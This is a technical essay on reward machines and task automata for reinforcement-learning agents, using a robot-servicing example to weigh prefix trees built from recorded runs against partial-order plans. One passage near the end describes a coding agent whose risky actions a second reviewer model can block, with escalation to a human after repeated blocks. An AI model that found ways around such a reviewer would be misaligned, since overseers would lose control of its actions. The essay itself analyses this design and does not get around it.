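The two logs differ mainly in how much their processes vary. A fine has fewer than four events on average, and all 150,370 cases follow one of 231 distinct traces. A sepsis case has 14 or 15 events on average, and patients may differ in which tests they have and how many times, as well as in the order of events. The tree would refuse 77% to 81% of the recorded sepsis cases, but some of those refusals might be justified, because the log may include cases that were handled incorrectly. The figure could be much lower for a robot with a fixed set of steps.

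If the process changes over time, random halves also make the test easier than real use would be. Both halves include old and new procedures. In real use, a tree built only from earlier cases would have no traces of a procedure introduced later.

More data does not reliably improve general process models. van der Werf and colleagues took samples of between 1% and 90% of each of two logs and used the Inductive Miner, a common process-discovery algorithm, to build a model from each sample. They measured each model's fitness to its sample, which they call recall. Recall was not correlated with sample size in either log, and in the fines log it was higher for less representative samples. A prefix tree is more predictable, because adding a trace never makes it refuse an ordering it already accepts. Its coverage may therefore grow slowly, but it cannot fall unless the process changes.

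A prefix tree accepts every trace in the log it was built from. One way to assess a model is to draw many samples of traces from the log, with replacement, but the tree will accept every sampled trace, whatever its real coverage. Polyvyanyy and colleagues therefore also create new traces by "breeding" recorded ones, joining the beginning of one trace to the end of another where the two share a stretch of activities.

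They prove that this produces only valid traces when the activity just completed always determines what can come next. The servicing job doesn't meet that condition, because what can follow O depends on whether the robot has already fetched the part. Joining POFRL and PFORL at O gives PORL, the invalid run that merging states by last label also admitted. If traces can be joined only where they share two consecutive activities, joining the three original recordings produces no new traces.

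### When the agent makes its own recordings

The formula and the estimates assume that recordings are independent samples of the valid runs. This assumption may be reasonable when different people do the job and the operator records all of them. It fails when the agent follows its own automaton and the operator uses the agent's runs as new recordings.

If the three-run prefix tree serves as the robot's plan, every new run follows POFRL, PFORL or POFLR, and coverage stops growing. After 100 runs, these orderings might appear 60, 30 and 10 times in the log. No ordering occurs exactly once, so Good-Turing estimates a missing mass of zero, and Chao1 estimates a total of three orderings. If all 15 valid orderings are equally likely when people do the job, the true coverage is still 20%. The Good-Turing estimate is correct for the robot's next run, which the tree is certain to accept, but wrong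 for the whole set of valid runs, because the tree determines which runs enter the log.

When the automaton supplies rewards instead, the robot can still find other orderings while it explores. But as it learns which route earns the most reward, it explores less and repeats that route. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes this narrowing in its method, Prob-IRM, where the agent's traces concentrate on near-optimal paths once it is using a learned machine.

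In Prob-IRM, this can make the learner forget valid orderings as well as stop discovering new ones. Because its sensors are unreliable, the method lets the machine ignore some traces, with a penalty for each, and looks for a machine that balances those penalties against its complexity. A valid ordering that has become rare can then look like sensor noise, and the learner may drop it. Earlier methods for noise-free settings had to fit every recorded trace, so they did not have this problem.

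In the paper's simple example, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The penalty for ignoring all the examples is 10, divided between A and B according to how often each occurs, and the penalty for adding a transition to the machine is 6. After one run to each place, the penalty for ignoring B is 5, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts only A. After a second run to B, the penalty for ignoring A falls to about 3, and the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B. It could alternate forever, although in the long run the switches take more and more new traces, about 500 million by the 100th machine. The paper describes endless switching as unlikely in practice, partly because agents settle on a narrow range of paths late in training.

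Prob-IRM counters the forgetting by generating examples from its current machine. It lists every path from the start state to the accepting or rejecting state, then forms every subsequence of the steps on each path. A path of three steps gives seven subsequences. The current machine classifies each subsequence as a success, a dead end or an incomplete run, and the learner adds these examples to the traces that the agent collected. In the experiments, each generated example had a quarter of the weight of a collected trace.

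In one experiment, agents learned substantially faster with these generated examples than without them. They had to touch a red, a green, a blue and a cyan ball in that order, using sensors that were right 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the examples help when labels are noisy, but the task had only one correct order, so the experiment did not test whether the method can discover other orderings.

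Generated examples would not help a prefix tree. It never drops a recorded ordering, and the only complete successful runs this procedure could generate from the three-run tree are the three already in it. The remaining 12 orderings have to come from people, other agents or runs in which the robot departs from the tree.

Suppose the operator follows an ordering picked at random from the 15 valid ones in one run out of ten, and follows the tree in the other nine. If all 15 are equally likely in normal use, raising expected coverage from 20% to 95% takes 41 of these varied runs, or about 410 runs in total. But an operator who can list all 15 valid orderings doesn't need to learn them from recordings. The robot could instead pick at random from the 117 orderings missing from the tree, but 12 of those are valid and 60 open a live panel, so on average it would open a live panel five times for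 every valid ordering it found.

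## Harmless reorderings and the cost of forbidding them

A reordering is harmless if the run still reaches the goal, breaks no constraint that anyone cares about, and has no unlabelled side effect that matters. An engineer who knows the rules of the job can check the first two conditions from the trace, but the third depends on facts that the trace doesn't record.

### Testing a swap

POFRL has four pairs of neighbouring steps. Swapping R and L gives POFLR, which is harmless because the robot can log the job at any point. Swapping O and F gives PFORL, which is also harmless. Swapping F and R gives PORFL, which misses the goal because the robot has no new part to fit. Swapping P and O gives OPFRL, which reaches the goal, but the robot opens a live panel.

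An unlabelled side effect could make even moving L dangerous. Suppose a technician in another building watches the log and restores the power as soon as an entry appears. In POFRL the robot has finished the repair by then, but in POFLR it is about to reach into the machine. No label records the power coming back, so both traces look like successful services.

In other swaps, one step uses up something that a later step needs, even though the swap looks harmless because every step still happens. In the simulated crafting world that Varricchione and colleagues use, many steps use up materials this way. For example, an agent can turn wood into a stick at a workbench, or combine wood and iron into a bridge at a factory. The planning model records whether the agent has wood, but not how much.

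Suppose an agent needs a stick and a bridge, and a recorded run goes: fetch wood, make stick, fetch wood, fetch iron, make bridge. Making both trips for wood at the start would leave the agent unable to make the bridge, though the reordering seems harmless. The second trip changes nothing because the agent already has wood. Making the stick then uses up that wood, so the agent reaches the factory with only iron.

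Planning models make such conflicts visible because they list, for each step, the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If a run does step a and then step b, the two can trade places without changing the result as long as

- a makes nothing true that b needs,
- b makes nothing false that a needs, and
- neither makes false anything that the other makes true.

Swapping "make stick" with the second "fetch wood" violates the last condition, because "make stick" makes "has wood" false and "fetch wood" makes it true. Swapping P and O violates the first condition, provided the model includes power being off as a precondition of O.

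For steps further apart, planners use causal links. *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Trapasso and Jonsson, 2025) defines a causal link as a fact together with the step that makes it true and the later step that needs it. Any step that makes the fact false must come before the first step or after the second. If every fact needed in a partial-order plan has such a link, every ordering the plan allows reaches the goal.

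Trapasso and Jonsson's experiments include resources that several agents share. In one simulated office, employees can enter a server room through a public entrance, but the door closes permanently once anyone goes through. An employee who arrives early and enters immediately takes the same steps as in a successful run but locks out the others. Trapasso and Jonsson's planning model includes the door, so in their plan the employees wait and enter together. An automaton that receives only one employee's labels cannot distinguish the successful run from the one that locks the others out.

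A prefix tree stores only labels, so it cannot supply the needs and effects that these checks rely on.

### Why permitting more orderings cannot lower the best result

The harm from refusing an ordering depends on the situation. Suppose the storeroom, the machine and the breaker stand along one corridor, with the machine 20 metres from the storeroom and the breaker 10 metres beyond the machine. The robot logs the job by radio, so L adds no walking. The table gives the shortest walk, in metres, that completes the job under each of three automata. The third also accepts orderings in which the robot opens a live panel but still replaces the part.

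| Robot starts at | Three-run tree | All 15 valid orderings | Live-panel orderings as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Breaker | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a robot starts in the storeroom and is allowed to fetch the part first, it picks up the part, walks to the breaker and returns to the machine. The tree requires the robot to cut the power (P) first, so it walks to the breaker empty-handed and has to come back for the part, which doubles the distance. A robot that starts at the breaker loses nothing, because cutting the power first is sensible there.

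In every row, the walk stays the same length or gets shorter from left to right. This is an instance of the general argument below.

1. Any policy that completes the task in one fixed sequence is also available under a partial order that contains the sequence, because the partial order accepts that sequence among others.
2. The policy earns the same under both machines. This requires the reward to depend on reaching the goal and on the cost of getting there, whichever accepted ordering the agent follows.
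3. The best policy under a machine is the one that earns most among those the machine allows. Adding policies to the choice cannot lower the maximum.

The best achievable value under the partial order is at least as high as under the sequence, from every starting state. By the same reasoning, the best achievable value under the set of all partial-order plans for the task is at least as high as under any one of them.

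Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that choose among a fixed list of high-level steps. In terms of the value of the best policy,

no restriction ≥ any high-level step at any time ≥ partial-order plan ≥ single sequence.

Varricchione and colleagues add the set of all partial-order plans and prove that this set does at least as well as any single plan. They state the theorem for any three machines for the same task, but the proof works only if the single sequence is one of the orderings that the partial-order plan allows. A sequence for building a rope bridge, for example, can beat a partial-order plan for building an iron one if the grass for the rope is close by.

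Both theorems concern the best policy an agent could eventually learn, and neither bounds how long learning takes. An agent with more orderings to try may need far more experience to find the best one, and if training stops early, it may have a worse policy than an agent with only one ordering.

The reward also has to include every harm that matters. In the table it counts only distance, so accepting live-panel orderings shortens the walk by 10 metres from two of the three starting places. The argument therefore supports those orderings just as it supports fetching the part first. If opening a live panel carried a penalty greater than that for walking 10 metres, the last two columns would be identical. Without such a penalty, only an automaton that rejects those orderings keeps the robot from learning them.

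In both papers, a planner derived the machines from a hand-written model of what each step needs and changes, not from recorded runs. The argument still applies to a prefix tree, because the tree for the servicing job accepts three of the 15 orderings that the constraints allow, and a tree built from one recording accepts exactly what a machine for one sequential plan would.

The loss may differ in size between human recordings and planner-generated sequences. A planner picks one valid sequence without considering where the agent is, but a person recording a run probably chooses an order that suits the circumstances. A tree of human recordings may therefore lose less in ordinary conditions than a machine built from an arbitrary plan, and lose more when conditions change.

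### One plan in two simulated worlds

Illanes and colleagues wanted users to be able to set a task by stating a goal, without writing a reward function or a list of instructions. In their simulated office, a robot moves around a grid where coffee, mail and an office have fixed places. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for each successful move and 10 for walking into a wall or onto a forbidden cell. When a user asks for coffee and mail at the office, the planner might return the sequence "get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail."

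The agent learns a separate low-level policy, called an option, for each step, and a higher-level controller picks which option to run next. Under the sequential plan, the controller has no choice. The partial-order plan requires only that the robot get the coffee before delivering it and get the mail before delivering it. This leaves six of the 24 orderings, so a robot that starts near the mail can collect it first. In a less restricted baseline, the controller can run any option at any time. A second baseline is plain Q-learning, which has no high-level steps.

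Each agent trained on four tasks, roughly in order of difficulty, from random starting positions. The results below are for the last office task.

| Learner | Training steps | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | typically 10 moves longer than optimal |
| Any option at any time | at least 1,800,000 for similar quality | at best 5 moves longer than optimal |
| Plain Q-learning | 3,850,000 | optimal |

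The final policies rank as the theorem predicts, with the least restricted learner's policy the best. But the partial-order plan reached a good policy with about 1/26 of the training that the controller with free choice needed, and that controller had still not converged after 5,000,000 steps. The plan's restrictions were worth having in this task because most of the orderings they ruled out, such as delivering coffee before fetching it, were useless.

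Both learners with options reused their low-level policies from the three earlier tasks and learned only the higher-level controller from scratch, so the 70,000 steps exclude the training of those policies. The comparison between these two learners is fair, but plain Q-learning had no such head start.

The second environment was a grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent collects raw materials and combines them at various locations into tools and other goods. Here the single sequence gave reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order plan did no better than the controller with free choice. This environment is an exception to the advantage Varricchione and colleagues attribute to partial-order plans.

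Illanes and colleagues point to a mismatch between the planning model and the world. If the agent walks across a tool bench while carrying wood, the wood turns into a plank, whether or not the agent wanted one. The model of fetching wood leaves out this effect, so it allows an agent that needs wood and iron to fetch them in either order. But if the path from the wood to the iron crosses a tool bench, only one of the orders works. The partial-order plan therefore allows reorderings that fail the third condition for harmlessness.

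This probably explains why the fixed sequence did better. With it, the agent has only one series of trips to master and can learn routes that avoid the benches. The partial-order plan allows several series of trips, each with its own chances to undo earlier work. Illanes and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

One tested remedy is to monitor whether the rest of the plan can still succeed. The monitor works backwards from the goal to determine which facts must hold before each step. These are the step's own requirements, plus anything the later steps need that this step does not supply. In the office, delivering the coffee requires having it, and fetching it requires nothing. During a run, the monitor finds the shortest final stretch of the plan whose requirements currently hold. If the robot loses the coffee, that stretch begins with fetching it, so the robot goes back to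 that step. If somebody hands the robot a coffee at the start, it skips the first step.

Monitoring made the partial-order plan do much better in the Minecraft-like world, though the plan still did not reach good policies. With monitoring, the guarantee about ordering also no longer holds. Illanes and colleagues note that the best monitored policy can be better than free choice among options or worse than the plain sequence, because the monitor changes which options run and so which policies are possible.

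### Every plan at once

Varricchione and colleagues build a machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. Their planner starts with an empty plan and looks for required conditions that no step yet supplies. Whenever several steps could supply a condition, or several orderings could protect a causal link, it tries each option, until it has found every complete plan. The "maximally permissive" machine accepts any ordering of steps that at least one of these plans allows.

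The three test tasks are set in the crafting world. In the first, the agent builds a bridge, either from wood and iron at a factory or from wood and grass at a toolshed. In the second, it uses a bridge of either kind to collect gold. In the third, it can collect either gold or a gem, and the gem requires an axe instead of a bridge.

| Task | Partial-order plans | Sequences they allow |
|---|---|---|
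| Bridge | 2 | 4 |
| Gold | 2 | 4 |
| Gold or gem | 3 | 7 |

For each task they generated ten maps of 41 by 41 cells, and trained a separate agent for 10 million steps on each combination of map and machine. Each move gave a reward of −1, and an episode ended after 1,000 moves if the agent had not finished. Every 10,000 steps they tested the agent from five fixed starting positions on its training map.

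In all three tasks, agents with the maximally permissive machine earned the most reward, those with one partial-order plan came second, and those with one sequence came last. The theorem predicts this ranking for fully trained agents, and in the experiment it appeared within 10 million steps. However, Varricchione and colleagues chose the maps so that the quickest plan would depend on where the agent started, which favoured a large difference. On the first bridge map, for example, the iron bridge is quicker from the upper half and the rope bridge from the lower half.

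The single-plan curves also pool all the agents of a kind, including those whose plan suited the map badly, so they show what an agent loses on average when somebody picks its plan without knowing the map. An agent with the best single plan for its starting position would lose less, and might lose nothing.

One illustrated run makes this concrete. On a map for the gold-or-gem task, four agents start from the same position:

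| Machine | Moves to finish |
|---|---|
| All partial-order plans | 60 |
| Gem, using an axe | 60 |
| Gold, using a rope bridge | 63 |
| Gold, using an iron bridge | not finished after 10 million training steps |

The permissive agent collected the gem, the quickest choice from that position, and finished as quickly as the agent whose only plan was to collect it. No agent with a single sequence finished faster. Because the permissive agent could choose among plans, it finished three moves sooner than the rope-bridge agent and succeeded where the iron-bridge agent failed.

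All three single-plan agents in the table could do their own steps in any order the constraints allowed, but they could not use other steps, so their failure is not evidence about reordering. The freedom to reorder accounts only for the difference between one sequence and the partial-order plan that contains it, for example between "wood, then iron" and "wood and iron in either order". A prefix tree rejects both unrecorded orderings and unrecorded steps, so the total gap between the top and bottom curves is more relevant for an agent with a single recording.

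The agents with the maximally permissive machine learned more slowly than the others in all three tasks, most clearly in the gold-or-gem task, which had the most plans. Varricchione and colleagues describe this as trading learning speed for the quality of the final policy, and recommend their method when quality matters most. The slowness may come partly from how they build the machine. Each state records the whole history of the run so far, so two orderings that lead to the same situation keep separate states.

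Even the permissive machine allows only plans that its labels can express. Varricchione and colleagues call a planning model adequate for a goal if some plan in it lists the labelled events of a policy that is optimal for the task, in an order that agrees with that policy. With an adequate model, the best policy under the permissive machine is also optimal for the task. Without a label for grass, the planner would never find the rope bridge, and the machine would reward only the iron one, however many orderings it allowed. Their models were adequate for all three tasks, so the experiments do not show how much an agent loses when a label is missing.

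### Free order without slow learning

If N steps can be done in any order, an agent may have to explore up to N! orderings to find the best one (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*). An ordinary reward machine also needs a state for each subset of finished steps, or 2^N states, so eight steps need 256. In the paper's experiments on a grid where an agent collects boxes, ordinary machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.

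Levina and colleagues' remedy keeps every ordering available but changes what the agent has to learn. In an ordinary machine, the agent learns a separate way of reaching box 1 for each set of boxes it has already collected. With their remedy, it learns just one low-level policy for each box. The agent uses each move to update the policies for all the remaining boxes, much as the 2018 reward-machine algorithm updates its estimates for every machine state.

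A higher-level policy chooses the order. For each remaining box, it keeps an estimate of how many moves the rest of the job would take if the agent went there next, and it usually picks the box with the lowest estimate. In an example with two boxes, the estimates are 12 moves for starting with box 1 and 10 for box 2, so the agent starts with box 2.

Splitting the job this way could make each low-level policy short-sighted. An agent that races to one target may overshoot and lose time on the way to the next. Levina and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for finishing a step when the whole run takes longer than the best so far. They prove that this preserves the optimal solution in small environments. When they removed the adjustment in two continuous environments, the agents settled on worse solutions. One agent, a simulated two-legged runner that had to visit several positions along a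 line, learned to reach the leftmost position without slowing down.

With the adjustment, the new method found an optimal policy for eight boxes. An older hierarchical method was the fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. With the runner, the new method was slower at first on three positions, but it was the only one to succeed with four. These results suggest that much of the slow learning under permissive machines comes from how the agent stores what it learns, and that designers can reduce it without forbidding any orderings.

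The method relies on the user to identify groups of steps that an agent can complete in any order. Levina and colleagues assume that these groups are correct, so their experiments do not show what happens when the user makes a mistake, such as putting P and O in the same group.

By contrast, Trapasso and Jonsson's method computes a partial-order plan for a team of agents, sorts it into one sequence, and gives each agent a machine for its own part of that sequence. For the servicing job, this would keep only one of the 15 valid orderings. The advantage is that each agent can learn alone, using the machines to determine when to wait for the others.

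In the first two office tasks, each with two agents, the team needed 600 and 900 training steps to reach a nearly optimal policy. A single learner that controlled both agents through a hand-written machine needed 21,000 and 65,000. The single learner failed with five or more agents, whereas the new method worked with up to ten. But the two approaches differ in much more than ordering, and Trapasso and Jonsson did not test a version that kept the partial order. The results therefore show that a team can do well with a fixed order, but not how much it loses by fixing the order. For future work, Trapasso and Jonsson suggest building machines that are not always linear, or computing several different plans.

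Only a few systems learn from traces, rather than from a planner or a user, that some steps can come in any order. *FORM* (2025) learns reward machines whose transitions can contain first-order logic, so one condition can cover a whole class of objects. In one of its tasks, the agent must visit two yellow checkpoints, in either order, before a blue one. An ordinary machine needs a branch for each order, but a condition about "all yellow checkpoints" covers both. Levina and colleagues point out that such a machine has a single state for the whole group, however many checkpoints there are, so it gives the agent no guidance on which to visit next.

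## Transfer between branches, tasks and environments

A prefix tree can fail an agent in two ways. It can accept too few orderings, so that a robot earns nothing for valid work. It can also keep separate states for situations that call for the same behaviour, so that the robot has to learn the same thing several times. The servicing job shows that one problem can occur without the other (the counts leave out the rejecting sink):

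| | Three recorded orderings | All 15 valid orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 12 states | 53 states |
| Smallest machine with the same language | 9 states | 14 states |

Replacing a tree with the smallest machine for the same language removes the duplicate states but adds no orderings. Recording the other 12 valid orderings fixes the coverage but adds 41 states to the tree, compared with five for the smallest machine.

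### One step, twelve states

The tree has a separate state for each order in which the robot could have done the finished steps. Once P, O, F and L are done, the robot only has to replace the part (R). Those four steps have 12 valid orders, so the tree has 12 states where only R remains, while the 14-state machine has one.

This matters for a learner that keeps separate values for each pair of environment state and machine state. If training runs follow all 15 orderings equally often, 120 of every 150 runs end with R. All 120 train the same state in the small machine, but the tree divides them among 12 states, so each gets about ten. A robot that settles on one ordering will eventually need only one of those states, but to find the best ordering it has to judge each branch from that branch's few runs.

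The gap in size grows quickly with the number of steps that can be done in any order. With eight such steps, a complete tree has 109,601 states, while a machine that tracks which steps are finished has 256.

### Sharing experience between machine states

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the 2018 algorithm that uses each move to update the values for every machine state, reduces this extra training. Toro Icarte and colleagues later proposed a variant that adds "counterfactual experiences" to ordinary Q-learning. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) explains that this makes the learner more sample-efficient by turning a single interaction with the environment into several experiences. Suppose the robot replaces the part after POFL. The same move would also have finished the job after PFOL, so the learner updates the values for that state too, and in this way trains all 12 states from one replacement.

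In small environments, full sharing removes the need for extra training. If two machine states accept the same continuations and give the same rewards for them, and their values start out equal, every move changes both values by the same amount, so they stay equal. A robot with the 53-state tree would then need no more runs than one with the 14-state machine. It would only do more computing per move, though that could be a serious burden with 109,601 states.

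Sharing experiences between machine states can mislead an agent that sees only part of its environment. In one of the test worlds that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for learning reward machines, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. One machine state means that the cookie is in the blue room. The agent can't find a cookie in the green room in that state, so sharing such an experience with the state would bias its values. The learner shares an experience with a machine state only if the same labels occur in that state in the training traces, which partly solves the problem. Across three such worlds, the version with sharing learned faster than one that treated the machine state as an extra input, but it was less stable.

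New recordings raise a similar issue. When this method switches to a better machine, it discards the agent's policy and starts again. A prefix tree has an advantage because a new trace adds states without changing what the old ones mean. If the operator adds PFOLR to the three-run tree, the tree gains the states PFOL and PFOLR. But the robot has no values for PFOL, even though it has already learned to replace the part in POFL. A learner that had stored its earlier moves could replay them to learn values for PFOL.

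Good coverage and duplicate states occur together in the maximally permissive machines of Varricchione and colleagues, whose states record the history of the run. Their construction gives these counts, including the goal state:

| Task | States that record the history | States needed for the same sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9 | 7 |
| Gold | 13 | 8 |
| Gold or gem | 20 | 11 |

The gold-or-gem task, where the permissive agents' slow learning was clearest, also has the most duplication. The duplicates may have caused the slowness, but Varricchione and colleagues attribute it to the machine's flexibility and did not test a version with merged states. They mention Q-learning over pairs when describing the training but label the agents "QRM" in their graphs. If the agents did share every move across all machine states, the duplicates would have increased computing time but not the number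 of training steps.

### Longer tasks

A prefix tree is only as deep as its longest recording, so the tree built from ab and abab gives the box-moving robot no guidance on a third box, even though moving it takes the same skills as moving the first two. An automaton with a loop can continue to the third box if the learner has put the loop in the right place.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out how deep a prefix tree has to be to determine such a machine. Their learner observes an optimal agent but not the rewards or the machine's state. It starts from a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for every environment state and every label sequence the environment allows, up to a fixed depth. This is much more information than a handful of successful runs would provide.

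In one example, an agent patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order. If it moves differently from the same cell after two different label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. The learner collects all such pairs, and a SAT solver searches for the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different states. A final step finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

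The learned machine always reproduces the agent's behaviour down to the depth of the tree. Below that, it may go wrong unless the depth is at least

|S| · u²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u the largest number of states the true machine could have. To prove this, Shehab and colleagues run two candidate machines side by side. An environment state and a state from each machine can combine in at most |S| · u² ways, so a longer sequence must repeat a combination. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same combination. Any disagreement between the machines must therefore already appear within the bound.

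For the patrol, with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256, though a depth of six was enough in the experiment. The learner had the agent's complete policy to that depth. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of demonstrations to future work, so the guarantee does not cover an operator with three recorded runs.

### New objects

Labels often name individual objects, so a tree recorded in a world with yellow checkpoints 0 and 1 has no branch for a yellow checkpoint 2 and rejects any run that includes it. The first-order machines in *FORM* avoid this by using conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints". The machine lists what the agent has visited since entering the current state, and moves to the next state once every yellow checkpoint is on the list. The agent also receives a yes-or-no entry for each checkpoint, showing which ones remain.

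Suppose the task is to visit every yellow checkpoint once, in any order, and then go to a goal. The number of states, without the sink, depends heavily on the kind of machine:

| Yellow checkpoints | Tree of all valid orderings | Machine that tracks visits | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 89 | 17 | 3 |
| 6 | 2,677 | 65 | 3 |

Some of the saving comes from recording visited checkpoints in the agent's input instead of in the machine. The agent still has to learn what to do when different checkpoints remain, but a single neural network can handle all these cases.

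*FORM* trains a separate policy for each machine state and does not share moves between states as QRM does, so extra states should slow learning. The results fit this. In the task with two yellow checkpoints, its first-order learner converged much faster than a learner using an ordinary machine with more states. In another task, where the two machines had the same number of states, the learners performed similarly. The number of states may not explain the whole difference in the first task, because the first-order learner also found the correct machine one round earlier.

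In the transfer test, agents that had learned a machine and policies with two checkpoints reused them in worlds with four and six. They kept the policy for going to the goal unchanged and retrained the one for visiting checkpoints, starting from its old version. They reached optimal policies significantly sooner than agents that learned everything from scratch. Those agents also had to learn the machine, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of reusing the machine from that of reusing the policies.

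The training method also makes the policies easier to reuse. In QRM, the values for one machine state depend on the values for the next, so changing a late step affects the values for earlier ones. *FORM* instead divides the final reward equally among the policies that contributed to the run, which makes them less dependent on each other.

This kind of transfer requires labels that include colour as well as identity, and it depends on the learner choosing the right generalisation. Runs that visit checkpoints 0 and 1 fit both "all yellow checkpoints" and "checkpoints 0 and 1". If the operator cared only about those two, the more general machine would make the agent visit other yellow checkpoints unnecessarily in a larger world.

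### New maps

A task automaton reads labels rather than positions, so an operator can use it in a building with a different layout. Varricchione and colleagues reused their automata across maps but trained new agents for each map, so their experiments do not show whether an agent can also reuse its policies on a new map.

A new environment can add labels that the old recordings lack. In a second patrol example, Shehab and colleagues put a hallway, labeled H, between the rooms. An agent that goes from A to B to C now produces AHBHC instead of ABC. A tree built from recordings in the original building would reject this trace at the second label, although the agent has visited the rooms in the right order. The correct four-state machine needs only a loop for H on each state, but whoever adds the loops has to know that walking through the hallway doesn't affect the task.

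A learned machine that works perfectly in one environment may fail in another. Shehab and colleagues treat two machines as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in the given environment. A new map can make different label sequences possible, and the two machines may give different outputs for those.

In one block-stacking example, more than 1,000 machines fitted the original behaviour the learner had observed, with a limit of four states. The robot should build one arrangement of blocks and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. It acts at random after either succeeding or breaking the rule, so its later behaviour doesn't reveal which happened.

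### Keeping the skills and replacing the automaton

If an agent's skills transfer to a new task, it may matter less that its automaton doesn't. In work by Illanes and colleagues, agents kept their low-level option policies from one task to the next and relearned only the controller. These options don't depend on a particular plan. For example, "deliver coffee" and "deliver mail" use the same option, which ends when the robot reaches the office. The agents also use every move to train all of their options, so they can improve one while carrying out another.

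For the servicing robot, this would remove most of the extra learning caused by duplicate states. The job is unfinished in 38 of the tree's 53 states, against 13 states of the smallest machine. Without shared skills or experience, the robot would have to learn what to do in each unfinished state separately. With one skill for each of the five steps, it would only have to learn which step to take next, and its controller would have a choice in 12 states of the tree and eight of the smallest machine. When the operator replaced the tree, the robot would keep all five skills.

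How much training this saves in practice is less clear. In the last office task, the agent with a partial-order plan learned far faster than plain Q-learning, but besides its earlier skills, it also had the plan and a simpler choice to learn. The main experiments do not compare the same learner with and without its earlier skills, so they can't show how much of the difference came from reuse.

Illanes and colleagues moved skills between tasks in the same environment, so their results also provide little evidence about transfer to new maps. In a building with a different layout, the robot might have to learn new routes to the breaker, the storeroom and the machine.

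Better skills do not change which orderings the automaton accepts. The three-run tree still rejects FPORL, however well the robot can navigate to the storeroom.

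## Stalls, and operators who loosen the specification

One evening the storeroom is about to close, so the servicing robot tries to fetch the new part first. The three-run tree, used as a filter, blocks the fetch action (F). The robot cuts the power instead, then returns to the storeroom and finds it locked. The machine is now off and still broken, and somebody calls the operator.

The operator will want to prevent this from happening again, and may do so in a way that permits far more than fetching the part early. The argument that cautious automata can backfire in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

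1. An automaton that accepts only recorded orderings stalls on a predictable share of valid runs.
2. Operators respond to stalls by changing the specification.
3. Their changes often permit more than the blocked run needed.
4. The specification in force can therefore end up looser than a moderately general one would have been.

The argument also assumes that loosened specifications stay loose. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) gives a reason to expect this in computer security. Users complain when a system denies them access, but they rarely notice or report having too much. Operators therefore hear within hours that a rule is too strict, but may not learn that one is too loose until after an accident.

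### When a refusal becomes a stall

If all 15 orderings are equally likely, the three-run tree rejects four out of five valid runs, but a rejection causes a stall only if the robot has no accepted ordering it can follow. On an ordinary day, a robot that can change its plan responds to a blocked F by cutting the power first. It walks further but finishes the job without anyone calling the operator. For such a robot, the missing mass is an upper limit on the stall rate. The two are equal when something else fixes the order, such as a work list the robot has to follow.

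Some agents already recover from refusals this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions, and when it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The system brings in a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the agent usually needs only one retry after such a mistake.

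A prefix tree handles exceptions badly. Suppose the operator approves F by hand. The tree has no state for a run that begins with F, so it also blocks P, O, R and L, and the operator has to approve all five steps. If the robot followed each of the 15 valid orderings once, the operator would have to answer 51 requests, all for harmless steps. The 14-state automaton written from the constraints would produce no requests.

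### Ways to repair one refusal

The operator has to change the specification before the automaton will accept FPORL. The narrowest change is to add that one trace to the tree, but the filter recorded only a blocked F, so the operator has to supply the other four steps from memory.

A broader repair lets P and F come in either order. The operator could start by listing the constraints that hold in all three recordings: P comes before O and F, and both O and F come before R and L. Dropping "P before F" then leaves six allowed orderings. Three of them are new (FPORL, FPOLR and PFOLR), and all three are valid.

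The operator could also edit the tree directly so that every transition for P or F accepts either label. This admits FPORL, but it also admits FOPRL (from POFRL) and FOPLR (from POFLR), and in both the robot opens a live panel. An operator could describe either repair as "P and F can go in either order".

The operator can also make two other repairs without thinking about the steps. One is to suspend the filter for the rest of any run that begins with F, and the other is to switch it off entirely. The table shows how many orderings each repair adds to the three the tree already accepts.

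| Repair | New valid orderings | New orderings that fail without danger | New orderings that open a live panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trace FPORL | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| List the constraints and drop "P before F" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept P or F wherever the tree has either | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspend the filter after an initial F | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Switch the filter off | 12 | 45 | 60 |

After the third repair, the tree accepts only six orderings, but two of them are dangerous. The single rule "no O until P" accepts 60 orderings, and none of them involves a live panel. An operator who had started with that rule would have had a more permissive specification and a safer robot.

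### How administrators fix refused access

The closest measured evidence on how people choose among such repairs concerns system administrators. When a server denies access to someone who should have it, the administrator has to change the settings, and can usually make either a narrow change or a broad one.

*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) is a quantitative study of such cases, collected from administrators' online forums and mailing lists. Administrators resolved 38.1% of them with insecure changes that granted too much access, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. The 2017 study attributes many of these changes to trial and error, and argues that administrators guess because the software gives too little information about the refusal.

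People usually write to a forum after failing to solve a problem quickly, so the share among all refusals could be lower. The figure still supports the third premise for difficult cases, and it comes from people whose work includes protecting the system.

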